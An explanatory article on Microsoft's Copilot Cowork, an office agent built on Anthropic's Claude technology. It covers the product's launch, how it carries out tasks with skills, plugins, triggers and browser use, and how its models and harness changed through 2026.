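# Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and its use of Anthropic's Claude

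## What did Microsoft announce on 9 March 2026?

On 9 March 2026 Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an addition to its office software that carries out whole tasks for an employee, such as rearranging a crowded week of meetings or preparing the documents for a customer visit. Until then, Copilot had mostly answered questions and written drafts. Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's president of business applications and agents, wrote in the launch post, *Copilot Cowork*, that the new product helps Copilot "take action, not just chat". Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and had released a similar product, Claude Cowork, two months earlier.

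Copilot Cowork is an agent, meaning software in which a model takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. For example, it might search a mailbox, read the results, then open a spreadsheet and fill it in. The model is the trained AI system, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that reads a request and decides what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the actions and applies limits.

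Cowork is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid AI assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office software. In March that assistant cost large organisations $30 per user per month, on top of the price of the office software. Every organisation that subscribes to Microsoft 365 has a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users, data and rules. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, that Copilot Cowork runs in the tenant and not on the employee's computer. Jared Spataro, who markets Microsoft's AI products for work, told Kahn that Copilot was "going from assistance to real doing".

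### The product Microsoft started from

Claude Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), says that programmers had soon begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides programming, and that the company built Cowork so that other people could work the same way. Anthropic released it as a preview on 12 January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026) reported that day. At first only Max plan subscribers with a Mac could use it. Anthropic extended access to its Pro plan on 16 January, to its Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January, and to Windows computers on 10 February.

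The user gives Claude access to a folder on their computer. Claude makes a plan and carries it out, reading, editing and creating files in the folder and reporting its progress. Anthropic's examples were small office tasks: sorting and renaming downloaded files, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. Anthropic also warned early users that Claude might misread an instruction and could delete files if told to.

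Microsoft emphasized that Claude Cowork ran on the user's own machine. Spataro told Soni of Reuters that most companies feel "very uncomfortable" with software that works only locally, and he told Kahn that Anthropic's product lacked access to the business data that companies keep in the cloud. His claim about cloud data was too strong even in March. Anthropic's January post had already described connectors, which link Claude to outside sources of information, and VentureBeat (2026) named Google Drive, Slack and Salesforce among the services Claude Cowork could reach. By June, Microsoft's own staff were running Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector to compare the two products' costs, according to a footnote in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026).

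At launch, each Claude Cowork user decided which folders and services the agent could access, while Copilot Cowork ran in Microsoft's cloud under the permissions and rules that the employer had already set for its email and files.

Anthropic has since moved closer to that arrangement. It took Claude Cowork out of preview on 9 April, in a release that covered every paid plan (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows*). In July it began bringing the product to phones and the web, with sessions and files available across a user's devices (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*). Spataro's description of a tool tied to one computer therefore fit Claude Cowork in March 2026 but no longer does.

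### The rest of "Wave 3"

Copilot Cowork was the main item in a set of changes that Microsoft marketed as Wave 3 of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Spataro described them in a second post that day, *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents*.

In one change, Microsoft added Claude to the main Copilot chat, alongside OpenAI's models, for customers in its early-access program. Press accounts differ on how new this was. Soni wrote that the service had previously relied only on OpenAI's GPT models. Kahn reported more precisely that Microsoft already offered Claude in Excel and in Researcher, a Copilot feature for long research questions, and that only its addition to the general chat was new.

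Wave 3 also changed Copilot inside the office programs. Copilot could now revise an entire Word document, or build a spreadsheet with working formulas, while the user watched and could undo any step. Microsoft had tested this under the name "Agent Mode" and dropped the name on 9 March, explaining that Copilot would work this way from then on. The Word and Excel versions were ready that day, and the PowerPoint and Outlook versions were to follow in the following months. Users could also create documents and schedule meetings from the chat window without opening another program.

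Microsoft also announced two products for 1 May. Agent 365, at $15 per user per month, registers, monitors and restricts an organisation's agents. Microsoft 365 E7, at $99, bundles Agent 365 with Copilot, the office software and security tools. Kahn grouped all of this under the Wave 3 name, but Microsoft's corporate announcement, *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, lists Agent 365 and E7 as separate items alongside Wave 3.

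### Four sample tasks

Lamanna illustrated Cowork with four tasks, each of which starts from a short request in ordinary language.

The first is a calendar clean-up. Cowork reviews the user's Outlook schedule, asks what the user wants to prioritize, and flags conflicts and low-value meetings. It then proposes changes. Once the user approves, it accepts, declines or moves meetings and blocks out time for focused work.

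For a customer meeting, Cowork gathers material from emails, past meetings and files, and blocks out time in the calendar to prepare. It produces a briefing document, a supporting analysis and a slide deck for the client. It also drafts an email to the customer with the main decisions and the latest files attached. Everything stays in Microsoft 365, where colleagues can edit it.

For the company-research task, Cowork searches beyond the user's own files. It collects earnings reports, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, analysts' commentary and news, prioritizing primary financial data. It then produces a summary to send by email, a longer memo that states its assumptions, and an Excel workbook with labelled tabs. Cowork attaches citations to the findings.

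In the last example, a team is about to launch a product. Cowork compares competitors in a spreadsheet, writes a document on what sets the product apart, makes a sales deck, and can outline milestones and the people responsible for each.

Three of these four tasks mostly produce files, many of which a user of the older Copilot could have requested one by one. For these tasks, Cowork adds coordination by producing a set of documents that draw on the same material from a single request. The calendar task goes further because declining a meeting immediately affects other people, and it is the example in which Lamanna spelled out the approval step. All four are demonstrations by the company selling the product, and Lamanna gave no figures for how often Cowork completed such work correctly or how long it took.

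Some abilities described in press coverage of the launch belonged to Anthropic's product. Soni's report lists creating apps, building spreadsheets and organising large amounts of data as abilities of Claude Cowork. Copilot Cowork could build spreadsheets from the start, as the company-research task shows, but it could not build apps until September. Microsoft (2026) told administrators on 8 September that app-building was arriving as a preview. The user describes an app in conversation, tries a first version, refines it and shares it with colleagues. Copilot had already offered something similar through a separate agent, App Builder, which Technology Record's *New app and workflow-building tools added to Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes as a way to make dashboards, calculators and other small tools without writing code.

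Copilot Cowork also gained the ability to work inside a web browser later, though VentureBeat had listed this among Claude Cowork's abilities in March. *(Co)work in Progress*, a running log of releases by the Microsoft employee ilyagrebnov (2026), records that the feature arrived in June as a preview through Microsoft's Edge browser and was open to all Cowork customers by late August.

### From limited test to general release

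On the day of the announcement, Microsoft was testing Copilot Cowork with a limited set of customers in what it called a research preview. It promised wider access later in the month. The investment firm Capital Group was among the early users.

The wider access came on 30 March, when Microsoft opened Cowork to its Frontier program. The program lets organisations try unfinished Copilot features early and send Microsoft feedback. These features can change or disappear. Access is off by default, so each tenant's administrator has to opt in and can then admit everyone or only chosen users. Each user needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. For Cowork, according to Microsoft's instructions for the program, the administrator also had to make sure that Anthropic's models were switched on in the tenant.

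Microsoft uses the word "Frontier" for several other things, which has caused some confusion. The E7 bundle is also called the "Frontier Suite", and "Frontier Transformation" is a marketing phrase for adopting AI in general. Kahn mixed up the early-access program and the bundle when he wrote that Cowork would arrive through a "Frontier Worker product suite". Customers could get Cowork without buying E7, as long as they had a Copilot licence and an administrator's consent.

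During the eleven-week preview, Microsoft added newer Claude models, apps for iPhone and Android, and plugins, which let Cowork work with another company's software or data. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* post of 30 March described the product as suitable for both one-off tasks and repeated routines such as a monthly budget review.

Cowork left preview and became generally available on 16 June 2026. From that day, any organisation in the world with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences could turn it on. In March, Microsoft had named no price but had told Soni that the $30 licence would include some use of Cowork, with more available for purchase. In June, it still required the licence but charged separately for Cowork tasks, according to use.

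Microsoft has extended the product twice more since then. People with an eligible personal or family subscription can now use Cowork in preview, according to Microsoft's support pages. In November, at its Ignite conference, the company released Home, a new starting screen for Copilot that puts ordinary chat and Cowork in one place. Users type a request there, and Copilot may suggest moving more complex work from chat to Cowork. Microsoft (2026) also confirmed at the conference that Cowork now offers models from OpenAI alongside Anthropic's.

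## How does Copilot Cowork carry out a task?

A Copilot Cowork task starts when the user describes the result they want. The model plans the work and carries it out with tools, while the user answers questions and approves certain actions. The task ends in finished files, sent messages or calendar changes. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, this usually takes minutes to hours, compared with seconds to minutes for a request in Copilot's ordinary chat.

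The customer meeting from the March launch post is a good example because Microsoft has kept using it in its documentation. Microsoft's *Introduction*, the first unit of a training course on Cowork, describes an account manager who will meet a customer in two days. The useful material is spread across emails, a summary of the previous meeting, a spreadsheet of usage data, and talking points in Teams chats. The account manager wants a briefing document, an analysis, and a draft slide deck.

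### The request

The account manager opens Cowork and types or dictates a request. A sample request on Microsoft's adoption site begins "Prep me for Thursday's customer review", then lists the latest emails and files, a briefing with an agenda, and a preparatory meeting with the team. The user specifies the results, and Cowork works out most of the steps.

A request can be up to 250,000 characters long, according to Microsoft's user guide of June 2026. The user can attach files from a computer or cloud storage, and can point Cowork to particular colleagues, emails, chats or meetings. The start page offers ready-made requests for common jobs, including "Prep for a meeting".

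Vague requests give worse results. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, a later unit of the training course, contrasts "send an email" with a request that names the recipients, the subject and the file format. For the customer meeting, the account manager should at least name the customer and list the three files. Since November, they can also name their company's brand kit, which stores its colours, fonts and writing style, and Cowork will apply it to the deck from the first draft.

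### Finding the material

Cowork then uses Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding relevant emails, files, meetings and chats, to gather what it needs for the task, including emails and files that the account manager did not attach. Work IQ is older than Cowork and also serves the rest of Copilot. Microsoft (2025) introduced it at that year's Ignite conference as the "intelligence layer" of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

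Work IQ draws on the content of emails, meetings, files, chats and calendar entries. It also uses what Microsoft calls contextual signals, such as who works with whom and what each person has been doing recently. These signals could help when a word search would not. For example, if a company has six spreadsheets with the customer's name in the title, the right one is probably the one that the account manager and a colleague edited last week, and a record of their activity would point to it.

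Microsoft lists these inputs in the training unit without explaining how Work IQ weighs them against each other. Microsoft does say that Work IQ respects the organisation's existing permissions, so the account manager's request cannot turn up a file they have no right to open.

Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, said Copilot needs such a system because of the volume of data. Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes across all its customers (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Every week they add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files. Any single company has a small part of this, but far more than a model could usefully read for one meeting. Spataro also claimed that Work IQ gives more accurate and efficient answers than "traditional APIs", the standard interfaces through which programs fetch data. This comparison comes from the seller, and an account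 manager can test it only by checking whether the briefing draws on the right emails and the current spreadsheet.

### The plan and the work

The model breaks the request into steps. For the customer meeting, it might search the mailbox for recent messages from the customer, read the summary of the last meeting, check the usage spreadsheet for changes, write the briefing, and then build the deck from the briefing and the analysis. At each step, the model chooses an action and the harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. If the mailbox search finds a complaint about a late delivery, the model can add a search for the details before it starts writing.

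According to Microsoft, Cowork starts on the steps as soon as it has worked them out, without waiting for the user to approve the plan as a whole. The user can watch the work and interrupt it. Short status lines such as "Searching OneDrive" appear in the conversation, and a panel on the right shows a progress bar and a log of the steps. The log does not break down some background operations, such as running a script, into steps. If Cowork used a script to calculate a customer's change in usage, the account manager might have to check the figure in the finished file.

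Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, so a task continues when the user closes the laptop, and they can pick it up on a phone. A task list shows whether each task is in progress, waiting for the user, done or failed. In March Microsoft said it was easy to have "a dozen tasks in flight at once", and a user who does this will depend on the list to notice which ones have stopped.

As the work moves from one kind of job to another, Cowork loads skills. A skill is a set of written instructions that tells Cowork how to do one kind of task. When Cowork loads one, a message such as "Preparing to compose emails" appears, and the skill's name shows up in the side panel. Cowork had 13 built-in skills in June:

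- Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF, for creating and editing files
- Email, Scheduling, Calendar Management and Communications, for messages and appointments
- Meetings, Daily Briefing, Enterprise Search and Deep Research, for gathering and summarising information
- Adaptive Cards, for showing results as interactive panels in the conversation

The customer meeting would probably need more than half of these skills. Cowork selects the ones that suit the request, so the user does not have to choose.

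When the model lacks information it needs, Cowork shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. The question might be whether the deck is for the customer's executives or its technical staff. The user can pick an answer or skip the question. If the user skips it, Cowork carries on with the information it has, so the account manager may get a deck for the wrong audience.

The user can also step in without being asked. A message sent while Cowork is working joins a queue, and Cowork changes course if necessary. The user can pause the work immediately or after the current step finishes. Cancelling ends the current task but keeps the conversation, so the user can type a new instruction.

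### Approval and results

When Cowork reaches a sensitive action, such as inviting the team to the preparatory meeting, it normally pauses and shows a dialog with the details. For an email, the dialog contains the full draft, and the approval button reads "Send". If the user cancels, Cowork skips that action and continues with the rest of the task, so the account manager can reject the invitation and still get the three files.

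In the launch example, the email to the customer remains a draft. The three files appear in an output folder in the side panel, where the user can preview or download them. Cowork also saves them to the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. Since November, users have been able to edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside the Copilot app (Microsoft, 2026), so the account manager can correct a slide without opening PowerPoint.

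The account manager still has to check the work before the meeting. In *Summary*, the last unit of the training course, Microsoft warns that Cowork has trouble with ambiguous instructions and may return incomplete results on complex tasks. It advises users to treat everything Cowork produces as a draft. Microsoft wrote that during the preview, but preparing for a customer meeting is still the sort of task it was warning about. The work involves several sources and several outputs, and an error in the analysis can carry over into the deck.

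### Custom skills

The built-in skills cover general office work. Users can write their own skills for a particular company's preferences, such as how customer briefings should be written.

A custom skill is a text file named SKILL.md in a folder on the user's OneDrive. It starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Microsoft's example is a skill for writing a weekly report, in which Cowork gathers the past week's sent emails and calendar events and summarises them by project. An account manager could write a similar skill for customer meetings, with instructions to start every briefing with open complaints, keep the deck to eight slides and never include internal pricing.

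Users can create the file by hand or describe the skill in conversation, in which case Cowork asks for any missing details and saves the result. They can also upload a skill someone else wrote. Cowork looks for custom skills at the start of each conversation and applies them when they fit the request. Each user can have up to 50 custom skills. Each skill can include up to 20 supporting files, such as templates or scripts, with a limit of 10 megabytes in total.

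Users can share a skill with colleagues, and any later edit by the owner reaches everyone who has it. This helps keep a team's briefings consistent, but it also spreads any mistake in the instructions. In November, Microsoft began extending skills from Cowork to Copilot's ordinary chat, according to its October summary (Microsoft, 2026).

### Plugins

A skill contains instructions, but a task may also need data from outside Microsoft 365, where many companies keep their sales records, support tickets or financial data. Cowork reaches this data through connectors, which let it read from another system and, in some cases, write changes back. A plugin is a package of skills, connectors or both.

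In one of Microsoft's sample tasks, which ilyagrebnov describes in the release log, an account executive asks which of this quarter's deals are at risk. Cowork reads the open deals from Dynamics 365 Sales, Microsoft's program for sales records. It compares them with the company's past deals through Fabric IQ, a link to the company's business data. A custom skill then scores each deal by the company's criteria. Cowork also checks the customer-service records, because service problems are often an early warning. Finally, it drafts slide decks for the three most important deals and attaches them to the meeting invitations.

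In this example, Copilot Cowork gets the facts through connectors and the company's view of what makes a deal risky from a custom skill, which someone at the company has to write first. Microsoft calls the scenario illustrative and warns that it may need configuration, custom skills, suitable permissions and data that is ready to use. A company with out-of-date sales records would get an unreliable list of risky deals.

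Microsoft's plugin store had nine plugins from other companies when Cowork became generally available in June. They included Harvey for legal work, Miro and monday.com for planning, and Moody's, Morningstar and LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group) for financial data. Organisations can also build their own. A user who has a plugin for Claude Cowork can upload it, and Microsoft's software converts it automatically.

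Microsoft added more plugins at its Ignite conference in November. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists 19 skills in the Sales plugin, for work such as account briefs, pitch decks and customer business reviews. These skills can use data from any customer-records system, not only Microsoft's. Plugins for Planner, which tracks team tasks, and Viva Engage, an internal social network, became generally available. A plugin that reports on a company's staffing and management structure became available through the Frontier program. Administrators decide which plugins their organisation can use.

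### Tasks that start on a schedule or after an event

Cowork can also start a task by itself at a set time. The user includes the schedule in the request, for instance by asking for a briefing every morning at nine. One sample request in Microsoft's training course is for a spreadsheet every Monday morning on the health of the most important accounts, with recent tickets and complaints.

Cowork first sets up the schedule as a draft. When users activate it, they can wait for the first scheduled time or run the task at once, which lets them watch and approve its actions. They can edit, pause or delete the schedule later. In June, Microsoft allowed each user up to five scheduled requests.

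By late August, Cowork could also respond to events in Outlook and Teams. The trigger can be a message from a particular person, a mention of the user's name, a keyword or topic, or the name of a calendar event. The user describes the trigger in ordinary language.

ilyagrebnov gives the example of a customer who writes about renewing a contract. When the email arrives, Cowork summarises the thread and collects the deal terms and the account's history. It looks at changes in usage, open support tickets and the tone of recent messages. In Excel, it works out what would happen if the company renewed at the same price, offered a discount, sold the customer more or walked away. The account manager gets a draft reply and a one-page brief with dates, risks and a recommendation.

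These tasks run with the user's own permissions, and by default Cowork prepares a draft and waits. The user can loosen this default for individual triggers. In October, Microsoft extended triggers to plugins, so an event in another company's software can start a task. Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork* explains that partner companies decide which events can do this. If such a task would send a message or change a record in another system, Cowork prepares the action and waits for approval.

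Event-driven tasks suit work where speed matters and the user cannot predict when the work will be needed. They depend on a good description of the trigger. If the trigger is "any email about the renewal," the system has to judge which emails qualify, and a customer may raise the subject without using the word "renewal."

### Browser use

Some systems have no connector and, like an old expenses website or a supplier's billing portal, may be accessible only through a web page. For these, Cowork can use Microsoft's Edge browser on the user's own computer.

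Cowork opens a hidden tab in Edge and works there, while the user stays in the Cowork conversation and follows short updates. The tab uses the user's existing Edge sign-ins. If the account manager has signed in to a support website, Cowork can look up the customer's open tickets there without a new password or a special connection. Passwords and sign-in data stay on the device, according to Microsoft's documentation for the feature.

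This design is also why the computer must stay awake. Most of a Cowork task runs in Microsoft's cloud and continues when the laptop is closed, but the browser tab runs on the laptop and stops when the laptop goes to sleep. Cowork then pauses the browser task. The user can return to the conversation and type "continue", and Cowork checks that Edge is available before it resumes.

Cowork brings the hidden tab to the front and hands over to the user when a site requires a security code or proof that the visitor is human, or when the site has ended the user's session. If the user cannot complete the step, Cowork stops and reports what remains unfinished.

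Browser use is off until an administrator turns it on. It works only when the user runs Cowork in Edge, not in the Copilot desktop or mobile apps. When the browser is unavailable, Cowork still does the other parts of the request. For an expense claim, for example, it can collect receipts from Outlook and then tell the user which step needs Edge.

In an independent test described in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, Nopanen (2026) gave Cowork a written specification for a simple agent and told it to build the agent in Agent Builder, a Microsoft tool that runs on a web page. Cowork filled in the pages and produced a working agent with the right data sources. In a second test, which combined a browser step with ordinary Cowork skills, Nopanen asked Cowork to run that agent, turn its output into a report and email the report.

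Not every attempt at the first test succeeded. In one, Cowork could not find the right data source on the page. Nopanen did not report how many attempts failed, so the test shows that Cowork can handle a complicated web page but not how reliably. Nopanen also noted that browser use does not work in scheduled or background tasks, because it needs an active browser session. This rules out some attractive uses, such as checking a supplier's portal every night. On 28 August, the post described browser use as a preview, although Microsoft's release log already listed it as generally available.

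### Building apps

A briefing document is out of date soon after the meeting. If the account manager wants the same usage figures before every meeting, a small app may be more useful than a new spreadsheet each time. Cowork can build one from a description, using its built-in App skill.

The user can also ask Cowork to turn the result of an earlier task into an app. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), an app can take its data from documents and spreadsheets. Microsoft suggests building an app when a team rebuilds a tracker every week or managers keep asking for a dashboard.

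App building became generally available on 17 November, along with Copilot Managed Runtime, the service that hosts the apps inside the organisation's tenant. Administrators can see and manage every app, which matters because tools that employees build often keep running after everyone has forgotten who owns them.

### Subagents

Cowork ordinarily uses one agent to go through the steps of a task. In its newest way of working, available since November, it can hand parts of a complex task to several subagents. Each subagent does one part and returns the result to the main task, where Cowork combines the results. The subagents run in parallel, and each can use a different model.

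In Microsoft's example, a comparison of competitors, a separate subagent researches each company at the same time, and the user receives a single brief. This task divides easily because the research on one company does not depend on the research on another. The customer meeting is harder to divide. Separate subagents could read the emails, the usage data and the news about the customer, but the deck can't be made until the analysis is done. The time saved would come mostly from gathering the information in parallel.

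Subagents are available only in the Frontier program. They work when the user selects Auto, which lets Copilot choose the models. Microsoft's announcements describe the method but include no figures on how much faster or more accurate it is.

### The Home screen

Until November, a user had to decide at the start whether a job belonged in Copilot's ordinary chat or in Cowork. Asking when the customer last ordered is a job for chat, while preparing the whole meeting is one for Cowork. Many jobs begin as the first kind and grow into the second.

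The Home screen, generally available since 17 November, has a single prompt box with a switch between Chat and Cowork, and one conversation history for both. When a user accepts Copilot's suggestion to move a request to Cowork, Copilot carries over the request and the relevant parts of the conversation, according to Microsoft's *Home* (2026). The account manager can ask a few questions about the customer in Chat and then hand over the meeting preparation without explaining the background again.

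A menu on the same screen leads to plugins and automations, Microsoft's name for tasks that run on a schedule or after an event. Several other Home features also affect how users start and organise Cowork tasks, but some are still in preview.

| Feature | What it does | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Keeps related chats, Cowork tasks and files together, with instructions that apply to all of them | Generally available |
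| Suggested tasks | Uses Work IQ to propose jobs for Cowork, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call | Frontier program |
| Today | Collects urgent items from mail, calendar, Teams and Cowork, and prepares drafts for approval | Private preview within Frontier |
| Workspaces | Gives a team a shared area for its files and its work with Copilot | Frontier program |
| Autopilot | Runs a separate personal agent, with its own account and mailbox, that works towards continuing goals | Frontier program |

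In the customer-meeting example, suggested tasks would let Cowork find the meeting in the calendar and offer to prepare for it. The account manager would only have to accept. For now, most customers have to write the request themselves.

Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's announcements at the conference and found that only 76 were generally available on 18 November, most of them for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For people who use Word, Excel and Outlook, Office Watch identified two features that had actually arrived, Home and the ability to edit Office files inside Copilot.

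## Which parts come from Anthropic, and which from Microsoft?

At launch, Anthropic supplied the model that plans a Cowork task and, by Microsoft's account, the harness that carries out the plan. Microsoft supplied the cloud service that runs the agent, the search through a company's emails and files, and the systems that control who can see what. The division has since become less clear because Microsoft has rewritten part of the software and added models from OpenAI.

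### What a harness does

A model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox or save a file by itself. To get a customer's recent emails, Claude returns a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as mail search, and gives the search terms. The harness checks the request against the limits, runs the search and adds the results to the text that Claude reads next.

A harness also manages how much the model reads. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant text tends to make its work worse. If the mail search finds 400 messages, a good harness would pass on the twenty most relevant and let the model retrieve more, rather than pass on all of them. On a long task, the harness also has to shorten the record of earlier steps, try again when a tool fails, and save enough information to resume after a pause.

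The same model can therefore do good work in one harness and poor work in another. Microsoft used Claude elsewhere in Copilot before March 2026, and with Copilot Cowork it also adopted Anthropic's way of running the model through a long job.

### The division at launch

Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork used Claude for reasoning and had the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork. Microsoft connected these to an employer's systems: the tenant, Work IQ, and the existing identities and permissions. The employer could audit records of Copilot Cowork's actions. According to Microsoft's release log, each task ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment in the cloud.

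Spataro credited Anthropic with showing what such an agent could do, and described his own company's role by saying, "Microsoft is all about commercialization." His account understates Work IQ's contribution, but it fairly describes where the idea came from, which Microsoft did not try to hide in March.

### What the companies have not disclosed

"The same harness" could mean that Anthropic licensed its source code to Microsoft, that Microsoft built its product around a component Anthropic maintains, or that Microsoft wrote its own version of Anthropic's design. When Cowork reached the Frontier program, ilyagrebnov wrote that Microsoft had "integrated the technology behind Claude Cowork", which fits all three.

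Neither company has said how much code the two products share, who fixes bugs in that code, or whether Microsoft receives Anthropic's improvements to Claude Cowork. An administrator who reads about a security flaw in Claude Cowork therefore can't tell from public information whether Copilot Cowork has it too.

When Microsoft's software converts a Claude plugin, it keeps the plugin's skills and connectors. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools that Anthropic published in 2024. The two products therefore package plugins differently but share much of what goes into them. This overlap shows a common approach, but it doesn't show that the products share code, because many other companies have also adopted MCP.

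There is better evidence that the harness has changed since launch. By June, Microsoft was listing its runtime, the program that runs the agent's steps, among the reasons Copilot Cowork cost less to use than competing products. It said the runtime found the right information and tools efficiently. Microsoft could hardly have claimed this as an advantage over Claude Cowork if the two products still ran tasks exactly the same way.

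*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers then moved the runtime from the programming language Python to Rust while customers were using the product. This meant writing the program again, so Microsoft has replaced whatever Python code Cowork started with. The engineers may have kept much of the original design, because those who change languages on a live system usually try to keep customers' tasks running the same way.

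Microsoft also offers an agent runtime to other developers. *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (Jaloza, 2026) describes changes that let this runtime serve many organisations at once, as Cowork has to. This shows that Microsoft can now build this kind of software without Anthropic, but it does not establish that Cowork uses the runtime.

### Local or in the cloud?

The clearest technical difference in March was that Claude Cowork's harness ran on the user's computer, while Copilot Cowork's ran in Microsoft's cloud. The Claude model itself ran in a data centre in both cases. "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug," Spataro told Kahn. He called Anthropic's product "a fantastic tool" but said it had limitations in a corporate setting.

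His argument was a good one for a company that already kept its files in Microsoft 365. Running in the cloud lets a task continue with the laptop closed and keeps working files off a machine that could be lost. The employer can also apply one set of rules centrally instead of configuring every laptop.

Running in the cloud limited what Copilot Cowork could do. Unlike an agent on the user's own computer, it could not sort a messy downloads folder unless the user first moved the files to the cloud. It also had no access to programs installed on the computer or to websites where the user had already signed in.

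Microsoft has since added its own local features, including letting Cowork use the Edge browser on the user's computer. In November, Microsoft (2026) promoted Copilot on Windows, where it can use information stored on the PC, take actions there and pass some work to models running on the machine. These additions suggest that working only in the cloud was partly a limitation, although Spataro described it differently in March.

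In July, Anthropic began releasing versions for phones and the web, with which a task's history and files are no longer confined to one computer.

The remaining difference is more about whose system manages the work. Copilot Cowork starts with Work IQ and the permissions, file labels and records that a company already keeps in Microsoft 365. Claude Cowork needs a connector to reach data in Microsoft 365, but it suits a company that keeps its files elsewhere or does not want its agent tied to its office software.

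It is harder to say whether Microsoft's arrangement produces better work. At general availability, Microsoft described Copilot Cowork as designed to be "more accurate, more secure, and lower cost" than other products, but it gave a figure only for cost. Both products in the cost comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison is a reasonable way to examine the software around the model. Microsoft did not include a comparison of the finished documents, which would have been more useful for judging accuracy.

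### From Claude alone to a choice of models

Cowork began with Claude as its only model. An administrator's notice, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), made Anthropic a requirement, so a customer that refused to use Anthropic could not use Cowork at all. During the preview, Microsoft kept up with Anthropic's releases and added Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8. (Opus is a larger and more expensive line of Claude models than Sonnet.)

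Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview in early June that Cowork would also support OpenAI's GPT. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, reported that Cowork had been "solely Anthropic-based" until its general release on 16 June. Even then, most customers could use only Claude, because the general version ran on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 was available in the Frontier program.

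The main change came on 9 July, when Microsoft announced the GPT-5.6 family for Cowork without limiting it to the Frontier program. Microsoft and OpenAI had tuned these models for office work, and Microsoft made them the preferred models for Microsoft 365 Copilot as a whole.

| Date in 2026 | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | The only models in Cowork | None |
| 16 June | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 for all customers | GPT-5.5 in the Frontier program |
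| 9 July | No change | GPT-5.6 family added |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 added | GPT-6 Sol added |
| November | Fable 5.2 added | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol added |

The table leaves out some models. In June, Microsoft offered a preview of Claude Fable 5 for complex tasks, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*. It came with separate data terms and was off by default, so an administrator had to enable it. Between July and September, Microsoft also added Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, along with GPT-6 Astra, to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those announcements covered Microsoft 365 Copilot as a whole, so each model may not have reached Cowork on the same day.

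Spataro told Kahn in March that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". Microsoft has since added models more often than that. Its Copilot roadmap lists six new Claude models and five from OpenAI between late April and mid-November, counting GPT-5.6 as one and leaving out an image generator.

Models from different companies use different formats for tool requests and respond differently to the same instructions. To support GPT as well, a harness designed around Claude has to translate between these formats, and its engineers have to check that GPT also stops for approval and loads the right skill. Since July, Microsoft has therefore had to maintain a harness that also works with models other than Claude, whatever it originally received from Anthropic.

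### How Auto assigns the work

Users can choose a model or leave the choice to Auto. When Cowork became generally available, ilyagrebnov said Auto would use Anthropic's models for visual work such as PowerPoint slides, and OpenAI's for detailed research with citations. A cheaper Microsoft model, Cowork 1, would soon handle everyday tasks.

For a customer meeting, that would have meant using GPT to research the customer's market and Claude to make the slide deck. OpenAI's technology could also contribute to the deck, because Cowork used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to create pictures. But in June, Auto could divide work between GPT and Claude only in the Frontier program, because other customers had no access to an OpenAI language model in Cowork.

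By late August, users could also set the effort level, which determines how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The levels are Light, Medium (the default), High, Extra High and Max. Higher effort takes longer and uses more credits. A user might choose Light to find the date of the last meeting with a customer and High to work out why that customer's usage had fallen.

Many tasks contain both easy and hard steps, so a single effort setting wastes money on the easy ones or puts too little effort into the hard ones. In November, Microsoft began letting Auto adjust the effort at every step for customers in the Frontier program. Auto uses a separate model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1 to do this.

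Microsoft-Decision-1.1 is a decision model, which answers a question by picking from a fixed list rather than writing open-ended text as Claude and GPT do. Microsoft had released the first version in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move*, describes the model as rating the options, which lets an application route a request or choose the next step in a task. In Cowork, the options would be effort levels. The decision model might pick a low level for a calendar lookup and a high one for reconciling two conflicting spreadsheets. Claude or GPT then does the step.

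The choice itself costs very little. Microsoft charges developers $0.042 per million tokens of input to Decision-1.1 in its standard global service, and nothing for output (Microsoft, 2026). (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.) At that price, 200 decisions with 5,000 input tokens each would cost about four cents. Microsoft also reports that Decision-1.1 is more than twice as fast as the first version.

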